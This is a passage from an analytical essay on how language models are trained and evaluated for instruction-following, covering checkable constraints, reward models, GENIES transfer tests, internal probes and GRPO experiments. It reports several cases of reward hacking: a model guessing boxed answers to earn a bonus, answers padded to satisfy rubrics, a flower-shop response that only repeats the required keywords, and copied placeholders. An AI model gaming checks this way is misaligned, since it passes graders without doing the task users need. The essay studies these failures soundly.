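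The developers filter out a prompt from this stage if the model already succeeds more than 80% of the time or if the larger model fails all four attempts. The second filter removes requests that are probably impossible, but success means passing the written checks, so a request that nobody can write a check for never reaches the filter.

Academic work narrows instruction-following in the same way. *Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) defines an instruction as a task description plus a set of constraints, and counts a response as following the instruction if it satisfies all the constraints. Code checks the hard constraints, and a model judge checks the soft ones, such as style and coherence. The task description gets no score of its own. A developer could add "answers the question correctly" to the constraints, but then a judge would have to decide what counts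 as correct, and the developer would lose the convenience of a code check.

Models do sometimes exploit checkable rewards in crude ways. In a later stage, Chang and colleagues trained Rufus-Air to answer difficult questions by searching the web. At first they gave a small bonus for putting the final answer in a box, which a program can easily detect. The model learned to collect the bonus by guessing without searching, so they removed it. They then required at least two successful tool calls before giving any positive reward. This confirms only that the calls ran, not that the answer depends on what they returned, so a model that already knows the answer can still meet the requirement with two pointless searches.

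### Partial credit and unstated requirements

When a request has several constraints, developers have to decide how to score a response that meets only some of them. Suppose the letter to the landlord must be under 150 words, include the date 3 March and be polite. One draft is short and dated but rude, and another is polite and dated but runs to 160 words. Both get two-thirds if the reward is the average across constraints, and zero if it requires every constraint to be met.

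Zhang and colleagues point out that averaging hides which requirement a response failed and may teach the model to neglect some of them, while all-or-nothing scoring gives too few successes to learn from. If a model meets each constraint 80% of the time, independently, it meets both of two constraints 64% of the time but all six of six only 26%. A weak model may fail every attempt at a hard prompt, and then all the attempts get the same reward.

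All-or-nothing scoring protects soft constraints better than averaging does, because the model can't make up for recommending shellfish by getting the paragraph count right. It can if scores are averaged, and since code checks are easy to write, a developer could easily end up with five hard constraints for every soft one. All-or-nothing scoring still doesn't protect requirements that nobody wrote down.

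Zhang and colleagues' solution is to take some of the failed responses, delete the unmet constraints from the instruction, and treat each response as a success at the shorter instruction. In the example, the rude letter to the landlord still gets zero for the original request but gets a full reward for "write a letter under 150 words and include the date 3 March". The contrast should help the model learn what "polite" requires. But it could also teach the model that rudeness is acceptable when the instruction doesn't mention politeness, which people usually expect anyway. How often this would matter depends on which constraints the models fail and how much weight the reused examples get in training.

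They tested the method on open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, using DeepSeek-V3.1 as the judge in both training and evaluation. Sharing a judge makes surface compliance hard to detect, because if a model learns to write text that DeepSeek-V3.1 wrongly rates as coherent, both the reward and the evaluation score go up.

### Length and the limits of reward models

Several public collections record which of two answers people preferred. Chang and colleagues measured the answers in three of them while choosing data for the final stage of Rufus-Air:

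| Collection | Average tokens, preferred answer | Average tokens, rejected answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 1,055 | 624 | 69% |
| HelpSteer3 | 439 | 373 | 18% |
| HH-RLHF | 79 | 73 | 8% |

The preferred answers are longer on average in all three, but this doesn't establish that people like length itself, since longer answers may be more complete and better models may write more. To isolate the effect of length, a researcher would have to pad an answer without adding anything useful and see whether people liked it more. A reward model is trained only on the recorded choices, so if length is easier to learn than completeness, it may reward length even when the extra words add nothing.

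Chang and colleagues report that final responses tended to grow longer during imitation and reinforcement learning without becoming correspondingly more useful. When they later trained against a reward model, they subtracted a penalty from the scores of overlong responses.

Grading does not always make responses longer. During Chang and colleagues' instruction-following stage, average response length fell from about 5,400 tokens to about 3,600. They attribute the shortening of final responses to checking only what a response must contain, since padding earned no reward and sometimes broke a constraint. When they also rewarded optional content, with around ten criteria per prompt, the model began writing long, repetitive answers to cover as many criteria as possible. A rubric meant to capture more of what makes an answer good can therefore reward padding, even when each criterion is reasonable.

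The final stage uses an open reward model with 8 billion parameters to improve qualities that no program can check. HelpSteer3 had the broader and more complex prompts, but the reward model scored the responses inconsistently, and training on these prompts made instruction-following and scientific reasoning worse. Prompts with complex constraints were also unsuitable, because the reward model couldn't reliably detect whether a response met them. After removing a set of invalid examples that had harmed other skills, Chang and colleagues settled on 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, whose recorded answers average fewer than 80 tokens.

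This decision is reasonable given the damage a biased reward can do, but it means the developers chose the requests partly by what the grader could handle. That is how the mildest of the three problems, less practice, would arise. Human labellers who skip unclear prompts have a similar effect. In both cases the selection happens before any answer is graded, so even a fully accurate record of the grades would not reveal it.

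Rufus-Air scores 76.9% on IFBench, a test of unfamiliar checkable constraints, while GLM-4.5-Air, the official release built from the same base model, scores 33.6%. Results are mixed on Arena-Hard, where a model judge compares open-ended answers. GLM-4.5-Air leads on creative writing by 60.3% to 53.0%, but Rufus-Air leads on difficult open-ended prompts by 89.1% to 55.0%. This comparison doesn't clearly show that training on checkable constraints displaced open-ended skill. The two models also differ in nearly every part of their training after the base model.

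Rufus-Air's creative writing score was only 38.6% before the final stage and rose by 14 points during it, so training against the reward model helped with requests that code can't grade. Chang and colleagues don't report creative writing scores from just before and after the instruction-following stage, so it's unclear whether training on constraints caused the earlier weakness.

### What developers leave out

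This much detail is unusual. Chang and colleagues complain that, with a few exceptions such as Tulu 3, developers say little about their training after the base model and are least likely to disclose the details another team would most need. They write that accounts of this training often read more like a system card, the document developers publish about a model's abilities and risks, than like a recipe anyone could follow.

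An outsider assessing the argument about vague instructions would want to know how much of a model's reward comes from code and how much from judges, what instructions the human raters get, and which prompts the developer discarded. The most useful figure would be how often an expert with plenty of time overturns the training grade. InstructGPT's guidelines are informative, but they date from 2022 and describe one research project, so they don't show what raters for current commercial models look for.

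Even a model trained with a fully published recipe may be shaped by rewards used to train other models. Rufus-Air's imitation data comes from 17 public datasets, several of which contain answers written by other models, including Kimi K2. *Kimi K2* (2025), that model's technical report, describes training that included reinforcement learning in real and synthetic environments. If graders at any stage favoured confident, well-organised answers, a model that imitates those answers can pick up the habit without being rewarded for it. The starting model, on which the tie-break depends, may therefore already reflect the preferences of earlier graders.

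### Why grading one turn discourages questions

When a request is vague, a good assistant often asks what the person wants. If asked to make a letter better, it might ask whether the letter should be friendlier or firmer. Training that grades each response separately makes it harder to learn to ask such questions.

In InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, each episode ended after one response, so a clarifying question could not earn reward by leading to a better answer in a later turn. It had to earn reward as a complete response, in competition with responses in which the model had at least attempted the task.

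Suppose half the people who type "Make this letter better" want it friendlier and half want it firmer. A letter is worth 1 to the user if it has the tone they wanted and 0.2 if it doesn't, so guessing averages 0.6. Asking first always leads to the right letter, so if the extra turn takes away 0.1, asking is worth 0.9. A rater who sees only the first response can't give credit for the letter that would have followed. If raters give the question 0.3 for being polite and relevant, and score letters by their own reading of the request, guessing still averages 0.6. Training then favours guessing, even though asking would serve users better.

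Ranking several responses at once may make the question look even worse. If a rater compares the question with four letters, each equally likely to be friendlier or firmer, there is a 94% chance that at least one letter matches what the rater had in mind. The rater can then easily miss the ambiguity, because that letter seems to fit the request perfectly.

InstructGPT's guidelines for the final evaluations list asking for clarification as helpful behaviour when an instruction is too confusing. But "make this letter better" isn't confusing in that sense. Anyone can produce a plausible response to it, so a wrong guess about what the user wants is easy to overlook. In training, labellers also skipped very unclear inputs, where a clarifying question would have been most likely to beat a guess.

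Longer training conversations don't automatically solve the problem. Each of Rufus-Air's 13,000 conversations ends with a graded response to the last user message, and the earlier turns are only context. This rewards the model for using what the user has already said, but not for an earlier question that got the user to say it.

To reward a model for asking a clarifying question, developers have to let the conversation continue and score the result. Someone has to answer the question, and a simulated user is much cheaper than a person. Amazon's training software can already do the mechanical part, which is to resume the model's work with a simulated user's reply and treat the whole exchange as a single episode. With a reward at the end, a question that led to a better letter could earn more than a lucky guess, and an unnecessary question could earn less than doing the work without asking.

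The obvious way to let a simulated user answer the model's questions about what it wants is to give the user a hidden goal, such as a firmer letter that doesn't threaten legal action, and score the final letter against that goal. The model then practices discovering a preference that already exists. Real users sometimes have no settled preference until they see a draft, or change their minds because of the question, and a goal fixed before the conversation doesn't cover those cases.

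## Whether instruction tuning teaches instruction-following in general

Every training recipe covers a limited set of requests, and developers rely on the model to extend what it learned to the rest. The decoupling argument depends on this working for requests whose results nobody can grade. Models clearly carry something over from the requests they trained on to very different ones, but it is harder to say whether what carries over is a disposition to do what the instruction asks.

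### Transfer to new languages and tasks

More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, and little of it concerned programming. Ouyang and colleagues found that the model could still follow instructions in other languages and about code. GPT-3's pretraining data already included plenty of non-English text and code, so tuning may only have had to teach the model the habit of answering.

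Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, tested how little tuning instruction-following requires. They trained two base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, on 1,030 good answers with the requests deleted. In other runs they kept the requests but used only one narrow task, such as writing poems. Each trained model then answered a broad set of new requests, and a model judge compared its answers with those of the same base model after ordinary instruction tuning. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality.

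| Training data | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Answers without requests | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Training on answers alone can teach a model what answers look like, but not which answer belongs to which request. The models must have learned the matching earlier, in pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues checked this by pairing an instruction with two good responses, one of which belonged to a different instruction. The base Llama model gave the matching response a higher probability 80% of the time, compared with 77% for the instruction-tuned version. (A longer response tends to have a lower probability whatever it is about, which may be one reason why neither figure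 is closer to 100%.)

A base model can assign a fitting answer a higher probability than an unrelated one and still not produce it, because some other continuation is more probable. After "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", it may assign a much higher probability to a tiramisu recipe than to a letter to a landlord, but a higher one still to another request, such as "Give me a recipe for cake". Training that makes every kind of answer more probable, whatever the request, can be enough to make the tiramisu recipe the most probable continuation.

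The results from the narrow tasks are more surprising, because poems are bad answers to most questions. Yet when someone asked the poetry-trained model how the US states got their names, it replied in ordinary prose. The mathematics-trained model also gave ordinary answers to most requests, though it often ended them with the marker that precedes the final number in its training data. Only the chess-trained model failed, and almost all its outputs were chess games. The researchers suspect this is partly because nearly all games open with one of a few moves.

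Hewitt and colleagues even got some instruction-following from Llama without any training, by adjusting its word probabilities with three handwritten rules. The rules made the response more likely to end as it got longer, penalised repeated words, and raised or lowered the probability of 15 particular words throughout. None of the rules depends on the request. The adjusted model won 24.4% of comparisons, about as many as the model trained on the best narrow task, and removing any one rule cut this to between 10% and 16%.

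This suggests that tuning mostly draws out an ability the model already gained in pretraining, as the simplicity defence assumes. But the comparison was with a fairly weak chatbot, and the researchers consider only one of the three sample answers they print from the rule-based model really good. They also can't rule out that Llama-2's developers included instruction data in its pretraining. OLMo's developers didn't do so intentionally, which makes its similar results reassuring. Such data has since become common in pretraining, so repeating the experiment on a current base model would reveal less about what plain text prediction teaches.

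Following precise constraints seems to take more practice. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compares training on a full dataset with training on smaller subsets chosen for quality. The subsets improved knowledge and answer quality, but the full dataset gave better results on IFEval, the benchmark of checkable constraints, so wide coverage appears to matter more for this skill than careful selection. Even with practice, the skill can be narrow. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that most models overfit to the constraints in popular benchmarks and did poorly on new ones. Drawing out a latent ability may explain why a poetry-trained model answers a question about US states, but not how a model learns to keep to 150 words.

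Tuning might also draw out either a tendency to do what the request asks or a tendency to write what a helpful person would usually write after such a request. The two give the same result for the letter to the landlord but differ when somebody asks for something unusual. Researchers have tested such cases for several years.

### Models that do the usual task anyway

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, tested whether models could tell if one sentence implied another. Some prompts described this task, with wording such as "Can we infer that...?" Misleading prompts described a different task, such as deciding whether the text was sports news. Irrelevant prompts put a remark about boiling bonito flakes for stock between the two sentences. If models used the prompt as an instruction, the sensible prompts should have produced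 much better scores than the others.

In most of the experiments, the models also had between 4 and 256 solved examples to learn from. Every model, including the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, learned just as fast with the irrelevant prompts as with the sensible ones. Each model did significantly worse with at least one kind of misleading prompt, but the kind varied by model.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Solved examples reveal the task, and a person who had seen 32 of them might also ignore the irrelevant text about bonito flakes. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023), a follow-up, points out that the original conclusion rests on an assumption about human readers. The tests without solved examples are more informative. In those tests, the 3-billion-parameter version of T0, an instruction-tuned model, did about as well with misleading prompts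 as with sensible ones. T0++, a larger version trained on more datasets, was the only model whose scores differed across all the categories of prompt. This fits the idea that broader training makes a model more responsive to instructions, although Webson and Pavlick thought T0++ still did suspiciously well at the task when the prompt hadn't requested it.

Those models are now several generations old. In a more recent test, *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) asked Qwen3.5 models to depart from familiar tasks. Models had to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, report the opposite of a review's sentiment, or give twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. They counted how often a model gave the usual correct answer anyway, looking only at questions it got right under normal instructions, to separate ignoring the instruction from being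 unable to do the task.

| Multiple-choice test | Smallest model (0.8 billion parameters) | Largest model (27 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (RACE-Middle) | 95.7% | 4.2% |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 79.8% | 0.5% |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 70.6% | 1.4% |

The smallest model almost always gave the correct reading-comprehension answer when told not to, while the largest rarely did. The five models share an architecture and a training recipe, so size probably explains the difference. But on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, the 27-billion-parameter model ignored the instruction to double the answer more often than the 9-billion-parameter model did, even though it was better at the arithmetic. So getting better at a task doesn't always make a model better at following an instruction to change the answer.

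*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* traces some failures to competition inside the model between representations of different tasks. A request to double an answer might activate both "solve this problem" and "solve it and double the result", and the model might sometimes perform the more practised task. Applying this explanation to the Qwen models is conjecture, since the two studies examined different things.

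Farajidizaji and Raina's results show that at least one family of models has become much less likely to ignore clear but unusual instructions. But every instruction they tested has a definite right response, so the results don't show how large models treat vague requests.

### The GENIES tests

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, addressed ungradable requests more directly. They imagined a developer who trains a reward model on requests where people can judge the responses, such as a grocery list for a healthy meal, and hopes it will also judge responses to an instruction to make sweeping advances in AI safety research. Nobody can score those responses directly, so the researchers tested easier generalizations of the same kind.

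They built 69 of these jumps, or distribution shifts, each with one kind of data for training and another for testing. In most experiments the reward model was LLaMA-30B with a new final layer that scored responses. It had to pick the better of two responses to an instruction, so random guessing would be right half the time. The training sets were small, about 650 examples each.

Some shifts were simply large, going from one subject to another, from easy problems to hard ones, or from English to Spanish. The reward model handled many of these well. After training only on Python programming instructions, it picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time.

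To interpret such a figure, one needs to know how well the model could have done. A model may judge Spanish answers badly because it has read little Spanish, and that wouldn't mean it had learned the wrong lesson from its English training data. Clymer and colleagues therefore calculate a ratio that they call elicitation:

elicitation = accuracy after training on other data / best accuracy after training on the test's own kind of data

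The denominator is an estimate of what the model is capable of. For the shift from Python to history, it was about 97%, so elicitation was 84 / 97, or roughly 87%. Elicitation was higher, at 96%, when a model trained on ordinary Python was tested on Python with altered syntax.

Random guessing is right half the time, so if the model's best accuracy is 100%, guessing gives an elicitation ratio of 50%, not zero. Training on the test's own kind of data can also teach a new skill or a shortcut, which makes the denominator, the model's best accuracy, too high. Clymer and colleagues dealt with the most obvious shortcuts by measuring capability on cleaned-up versions of some datasets. They also report a stricter measure, differential elicitation, which first subtracts the accuracy of an untrained baseline. The baseline chooses the response with lower perplexity, meaning the one the original language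 model predicts better.

The reward model seems not to have learned to recognise instruction-following in general, although its results on the large shifts alone would suggest that it had. Other shifts tested this by separating obedience from things that normally go with it. In one dataset, for example, a prompt asks the responder to name an animal that barks without answering in capital letters, but offers $100 for using capitals. After training on a mixture of ordinary instructions and exam questions, the reward model preferred blatantly disobedient responses when the prompt offered a reward for disobeying.

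Models trained on the same subjects that had transferred so well also failed many of these tests:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Best accuracy after training on the test's kind of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Science questions that ask for a wrong answer | 42% | 95% |
| Python | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 59% | 94% |
| US history | Requests for unhelpful answers | 12% | 100% |
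| Mathematics | Instructions with a reward for disobeying | 46% | 92% |
| Visual pattern puzzles | Questions that tempt people into a logical mistake | 13% | 100% |

The history-trained model's 12% is far below chance, so it must have been choosing the helpful answer fairly consistently when the instruction asked for an unhelpful one. The last column shows that it could have learned to distinguish obedience from helpfulness. Its training data never required this, because the obedient response was always the helpful one too.

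### What the reward model seems to have learned

Clymer and colleagues noticed that the trained reward model made many of the same mistakes as the untrained baseline. It agreed with the baseline on 70% of test examples but was right on only 66%, so it was better at predicting which response looked like ordinary text than which one followed the instruction.

Hewitt and colleagues' matching test measures whether a language model assigns a higher probability to the right response than to a good response to some other request, and the model usually does. The untrained GENIES baseline applies nearly the same rule, but has to choose between two responses to the *same* request. Likelihood is a good guide to whether a response is about tiramisu, but it doesn't reliably show whether the response obeys an odd instruction about tiramisu, because people on the internet seldom write deliberately wrong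 recipes.

It isn't obvious why a trained reward model would behave like this, since its final layer starts out random and so the model has no built-in preference for likely text. It may have learned low perplexity as a shortcut, because the better response in training was usually the likelier one. If so, the mistakes should have overlapped most after training on data where the shortcut worked best, but the two were only weakly correlated. Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that training picks up on features that are common in pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable persona, though they describe their evidence for this as weak too.

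As models grew from 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, accuracy improved on the large shifts but not, on average, on the shifts designed to separate obedience from the traits that usually accompany it. That range is narrow and the models are old, so the trend may not have continued.

The researchers then chose 15 difficult and varied shifts as a benchmark and compared several training methods. The best, mass mean shift, averages the model's internal activity on good responses and on bad ones, then uses the difference between the averages to judge new responses. It scored roughly at chance or below on 6 of the 15 shifts. Ordinary fine-tuning did better on the kind of data used in training (94% against 86%) but worse after a shift, so a developer who chose between the two by their scores on familiar data would have picked the one that generalized worse. Clymer and colleagues chose these shifts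 partly for their difficulty, so the six failures are not an estimate of how often reward models fail in general.

### Why a high average can mislead

Suppose one reward model checks whether a response obeys the instruction, and another checks whether it resembles a typical helpful answer. In 950 out of 1,000 test comparisons, the obedient response is also the typical one. The second model then scores 95%, although it gets the other 50 wrong. Adding more comparisons of the same sort would leave the score at 95% and would not reveal what the model had learned. Similarly, for generated responses, *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports that overall accuracy on checkable constraints can hide losses on particular constraints when a model reasons before answering.

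Researchers can often correct such a fault once they find it. For most of the shifts they tried, Clymer and colleagues found that adding just 6 examples of the kind used in the test to about 650 training examples completely changed the result. Length was an exception, because a reward model trained on data that favored shorter responses kept relying on length even when a tenth of the examples contradicted that rule.

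This helps with clear instructions, because developers can write a few requests for wrong answers and grade the responses correctly. But correcting the reward model with a few example lists of risky lease clauses requires someone who knows which lists are incomplete. A property lawyer could supply those examples, but nobody can yet supply comparable ones for "make sweeping advances in AI safety research".

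GENIES tests reward models, and Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a model that writes its own responses may behave differently. Such a model might never produce the strange disobedient answer that a reward model would prefer when shown it. But a reward model that is right on average may still do damage, because reward hacking exploits its worst mistakes.

Farajidizaji and Raina's multiple-choice test nearly repeats one GENIES test on current models that act, since both ask for wrong answers to science questions. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model nearly always complied. This is progress, but the model may have learned a more general form of obedience, or its much larger training set may have included enough unusual requests to cover this one. Only the first explanation would give much reason to expect the model to follow requests that nobody can grade.

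The GENIES tests also provide little evidence about vague instructions. Clymer and colleagues define instruction-following as reliably avoiding egregious violations on any commonsense reading, and most of their test pairs contrast a clearly good response with a clearly bad one. A vague instruction like "Make this letter better" has too many acceptable answers to fit that design.

### Looking for a signal inside the model

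Another approach is to look for instruction-following in the model's internal activity. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from this activity whether a response follows its instruction. If a probe trained on some instructions also worked on very different ones, that would suggest the model represents compliance in a general way.

In *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) found that their probes carried over to new tasks with the same kinds of instruction, but not to new kinds of instruction, which are the ones that matter for the decoupling argument. In a hypothetical example, a probe trained to detect whether an email stayed within its word limit might work for a poem with a word limit, but not for an email that had to include a keyword.

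Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, looked for a universal instruction-following mechanism in three models with between 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters. Their nine tasks ranged from writing a sentence of a given length to writing a positive review. A single probe trained on all nine tasks generally did worse than specialised ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 72%, while the specialised probes ranged from 69% for topic to 82% for character counts. Some probes worked on related tasks, but transfer was mostly weak. Erasing the information used by the general probe barely affected most specialised probes.

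They also found that probes could detect compliance with structural requirements, such as word counts and JSON formatting, in the network's first layers, while sentiment and topic became clearest in later layers. Compliance with requirements that code can check therefore tended to be detectable in earlier layers than compliance with those that take judgement. They conclude that following instructions means coordinating many separate language skills.

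Heo and colleagues found a signal of compliance before the model began its response, but Rocchetti and Ferrara found almost none until writing was under way. This may be partly because some of Rocchetti and Ferrara's examples came from existing datasets. When a model hasn't written a response itself, its earlier activity can't show whether that response will comply.

The absence of a universal signal probably doesn't count much against step 1 of the decoupling argument. A conscientious person also uses different skills to count words and to cheer somebody up, and may not have the same feeling of having complied after both. A general disposition to follow instructions could consist in reliably using the right skill for each request, which isn't quite the same as having the shared signal of success that the probes tested for.

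A positive result would need similar caution. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examines cases in which two instructions conflict. It reports that a probe could predict which one Llama 3.1 8B would follow with a score of up to 0.97, 17 points better than a prediction from surface features of the prompt. However, the paper points out that a model able to produce both outcomes must distinguish them internally, so an accurate probe is to be expected. The probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model applies a general rule about whom to obey.

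Evidence from behaviour has the same weakness. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) looks for abilities that rise and fall together across many models and benchmarks, and identifies a separate ability to follow detailed instructions. But one of the two tests most strongly associated with it is TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common misconceptions. The label "instruction-following" is therefore an interpretation, and "answering carefully" might fit just as well.

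Asking the model what it has learned may not answer the question either. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B learned to obey five artificial constraints when writing recipes. Standard fine-tuning made it worse at reporting those constraints, and devoting 2% of the training data to explicit descriptions of them didn't fix this. The experiment is small, but it gives an example of a model following a rule it can't reliably state.

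Developers could use a dependable internal signal of compliance where graders can't check the response, but the signal isn't good enough for that yet. Heo et al. (2025), in *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?*, found that internal activity gave somewhat better estimates of compliance than other methods, but remained inadequate in more complex cases. Existing methods struggled most when the model had made a subtle error, and omitting one bad clause from a list is an error of that kind.

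## Training experiments with constraints checked by code

Researchers can also test the worry by rewarding a model only for meeting constraints that code can check, then comparing it with the original model. The experiments below use open models with 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, mostly at the small end. The results may not hold for commercial models, whose developers combine many kinds of reward.

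All of them use GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt and makes the above-average ones more likely.

### Gains on constraints and a loss elsewhere

Pyatkin and colleagues, who found that most models overfit to familiar constraints, also looked for a training method that would do better. They took ordinary requests from Tulu 3's imitation data and attached up to six constraints to each. The constraints came from IFEval's 25 types and 29 new types, such as never using the same word twice. Code checked each constraint, and the reward was a weighted sum of the constraints met, regardless of whether the response answered the request.

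Their main starting point was the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model as it stood after preference training. Tulu 3's own final stage began from the same model, so there are two outcomes to compare:

| Test | Starting model | After Tulu 3's own final stage | After Pyatkin and colleagues' training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (familiar constraints) | 81.1 | 82.4 | 92.2 |
| IFBench (unfamiliar constraints) | 25.5 | 28.9 | 44.6 |
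| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 33.5 | 34.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.3 | 87.6 | 83.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.7 | 68.2 | 66.4 |

The IFBench result is impressive because none of its constraint types appeared in training, so the model must have learned something broader than the particular rules it practised. In a separate experiment, Pyatkin and colleagues left whole categories of constraint out of training. Leaving out changes of case or detectable formats barely affected the IFEval score, but leaving out length or keywords lowered it more.

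The model also lost more than a third of its AlpacaEval score, which the paper describes as slight harm. AlpacaEval's requests are open-ended and don't ask for keywords, so the loss can't come only from squeezing awkward keywords into answers. Training seems to have changed how the model responds more broadly. Its mathematics and general knowledge declined much less, so this doesn't look like general damage. Part of the fall could reflect a change of style that AlpacaEval's model judge scores lower. With that reservation, the result fits displacement, because the model became worse at open-ended requests.

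Tulu 3's own final stage caused no such loss, so rewarding constraints doesn't always lead to it. The amount of constraint training and how much other behavior is rewarded alongside it probably matter, but the two runs differ in too many ways to say which difference was responsible.

Pyatkin and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B directly from its base model, without instruction tuning first. It scored 53.7 on IFBench, well above the Tulu model, but only 1.1 on AlpacaEval. Someone choosing between the two by their constraint scores would therefore pick the model that answers ordinary questions very poorly.

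### The flower-shop answer

One of the printed examples starts from a short algebra problem. A flower shop sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and every 1 yuan off the price sells another 25 pots a day. The task is to find the price cut that gives the highest daily profit. If the cut is x yuan, the daily profit is (40 − x)(20 + 25x), which reaches its maximum of 10,404 yuan at x = 19.6.

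The prompt also requires the answer to have at least 972 words, use "interview" at least five times, include the words "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder", and highlight at least six sections. The model's response only repeats those five keywords in bold and contains no algebra or price.

This is about as crude as the invented Tang dynasty answer, which seemed too unnatural for a trained model to write. But the starting model's tendency to write useful answers keeps training from reinforcing crude ones only if some of the useful answers also pass the check. Very few natural solutions to a short algebra problem are 972 words long and mention shoulders and interviews. When almost no ordinary attempts pass, training reinforces a block of repeated keywords even if the model writes one only occasionally.

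The example fits the most extreme form of surface compliance, since it could pass only a grader that counts words. But a single example doesn't show how often this happens.

Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDECORATOR*, tried to measure how often models pass a check without fulfilling the intent of the request. In their example, a prompt asks for a blog title inside double angle brackets and shows the format with the bracketed word "title", which a model can copy to pass the check. They wrote trap prompts that invite such shortcuts, kept the results out of the reward so that the model couldn't learn to avoid detection, and counted copied placeholders, dummy lists and pointless repetition. The rate fell from 14.53% to 7.60% when they added a model judge and gave no reward to responses that it judged not to fulfill the intent of the request. Because they designed the prompts to tempt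 the model, neither figure estimates how often a model would take these shortcuts with ordinary requests.

### Judging the answer without the constraint

Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate responses to the IFEval and IFBench prompts from 1 to 10, showing it the prompts without their constraints. The starting model's responses got higher ratings on both sets, while the trained model's passed more of the code checks. The researchers conclude that the starting model is better at following the general instruction and the trained model is better at following constraints.

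However, this test can penalize a model for obeying the prompt. If a user asks for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice, any recipe that obeys will read strangely, and a judge who doesn't know about the rule will mark it down. A model that ignores the rule will score better. Some of the gap between the two models is therefore due to one of them following the prompt more closely, and we can't tell how much from the ratings alone.

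In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on Pyatkin and colleagues' released data, about 95,000 prompts, in five set-ups: Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, each with and without written reasoning before the answer, and the same Tulu model. On average, the share of constraints satisfied on IFBench rose from 27% to 45%. GPT-5.6 Sol rated how well the responses answered the underlying request, and its average rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Ratings fell in all five set-ups, so the original finding wasn't limited to one model.

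Yoon and colleagues also trained the same five models with an additional reward for staying close to a natural answer. They looked only at prompts where the starting model had failed the constraint and the trained model passed. Quality on those prompts fell by 2.05 points when code alone provided the reward, and by 0.28 with the additional reward. If obeying the constraints inherently lowered quality that much, both versions should have lost a lot. The comparison isn't perfect, because the second version passed fewer prompts overall, and those may have been the ones where a good answer and the constraint were easiest to combine. Even so, most of the loss looks avoidable.

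Yoon and colleagues found the same pattern in the published Olmo 3 models. They compared three pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning. In every pair, the later model satisfied more of IFBench's constraints but gave worse answers to the requests. This makes it more likely that surface compliance explains the rising general-quality scores that Olmo 3's developers reported, at least on prompts with constraints. The comparison doesn't prove that constraint training caused the worse answers, because the reinforcement learning also rewarded other tasks.

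### Paying for the answer as well

Pyatkin and colleagues tried to restore the balance with a second grader. They scored each response with an open reward model and combined that score, S, with the constraint reward, V:

| Constraint reward | Reward model's score | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| V > 0 | S > 7 | V + 1 |
| V > 0 | S ≤ 7 | V − 0.5 |
| V ≤ 0 | any | V |

They chose 7 because it was roughly the reward model's average score. Suppose each constraint is worth one point. A response that meets three constraints but reads badly gets 2.5, while one that meets two and reads well gets 3. A decent solution to the flower-shop problem could then score higher than the block of keywords despite missing a requirement. A good answer that meets no constraint still gets no reward for its quality.

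After 1,100 training steps, the model scored 86.1 on IFEval, 30 on IFBench and 31.6 on AlpacaEval. It avoided most of the AlpacaEval loss, but it kept less than half of the IFEval gain and less than a quarter of the IFBench gain. This looks like the substitutes case in the teacher example. But the usual runs lasted about 2,000 steps, so stopping earlier may explain some of the difference. The reward model and AlpacaEval's judge may also both give higher scores to confident, tidy answers, in which case the AlpacaEval score overstates how much usefulness the model recovered.

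Yoon and colleagues used an additional reward, which they call CALIF, that needs no second grader. For each response, they calculate the probability that the starting model assigns to it as an answer to the request *without* the constraints. A block of repeated keywords is a very improbable answer to a question about flower prices.

Rewarding that probability directly taught the models to write highly predictable text, such as repeated phrases, so Yoon and colleagues set a range for each prompt. The range runs from the probability of an answer that the starting model wrote with the constraints in the prompt to the probability of one it wrote without them. A response inside the range gets a small bonus if it meets at least one constraint. A response below the range gets only its constraint reward, and one above the range gets no reward at all.

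With this reward, average constraint satisfaction rose from 27% to about 35%, less than half the gain from rewarding code checks alone. Quality was 4.59, slightly above its starting value. The reward deliberately builds in the tie-break that the starting model can provide. All of these runs also had an ordinary penalty for drifting from the starting model, but it was weak (β = 0.001) and didn't protect the models trained with code checks alone.

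### Whether hard constraints teach soft ones

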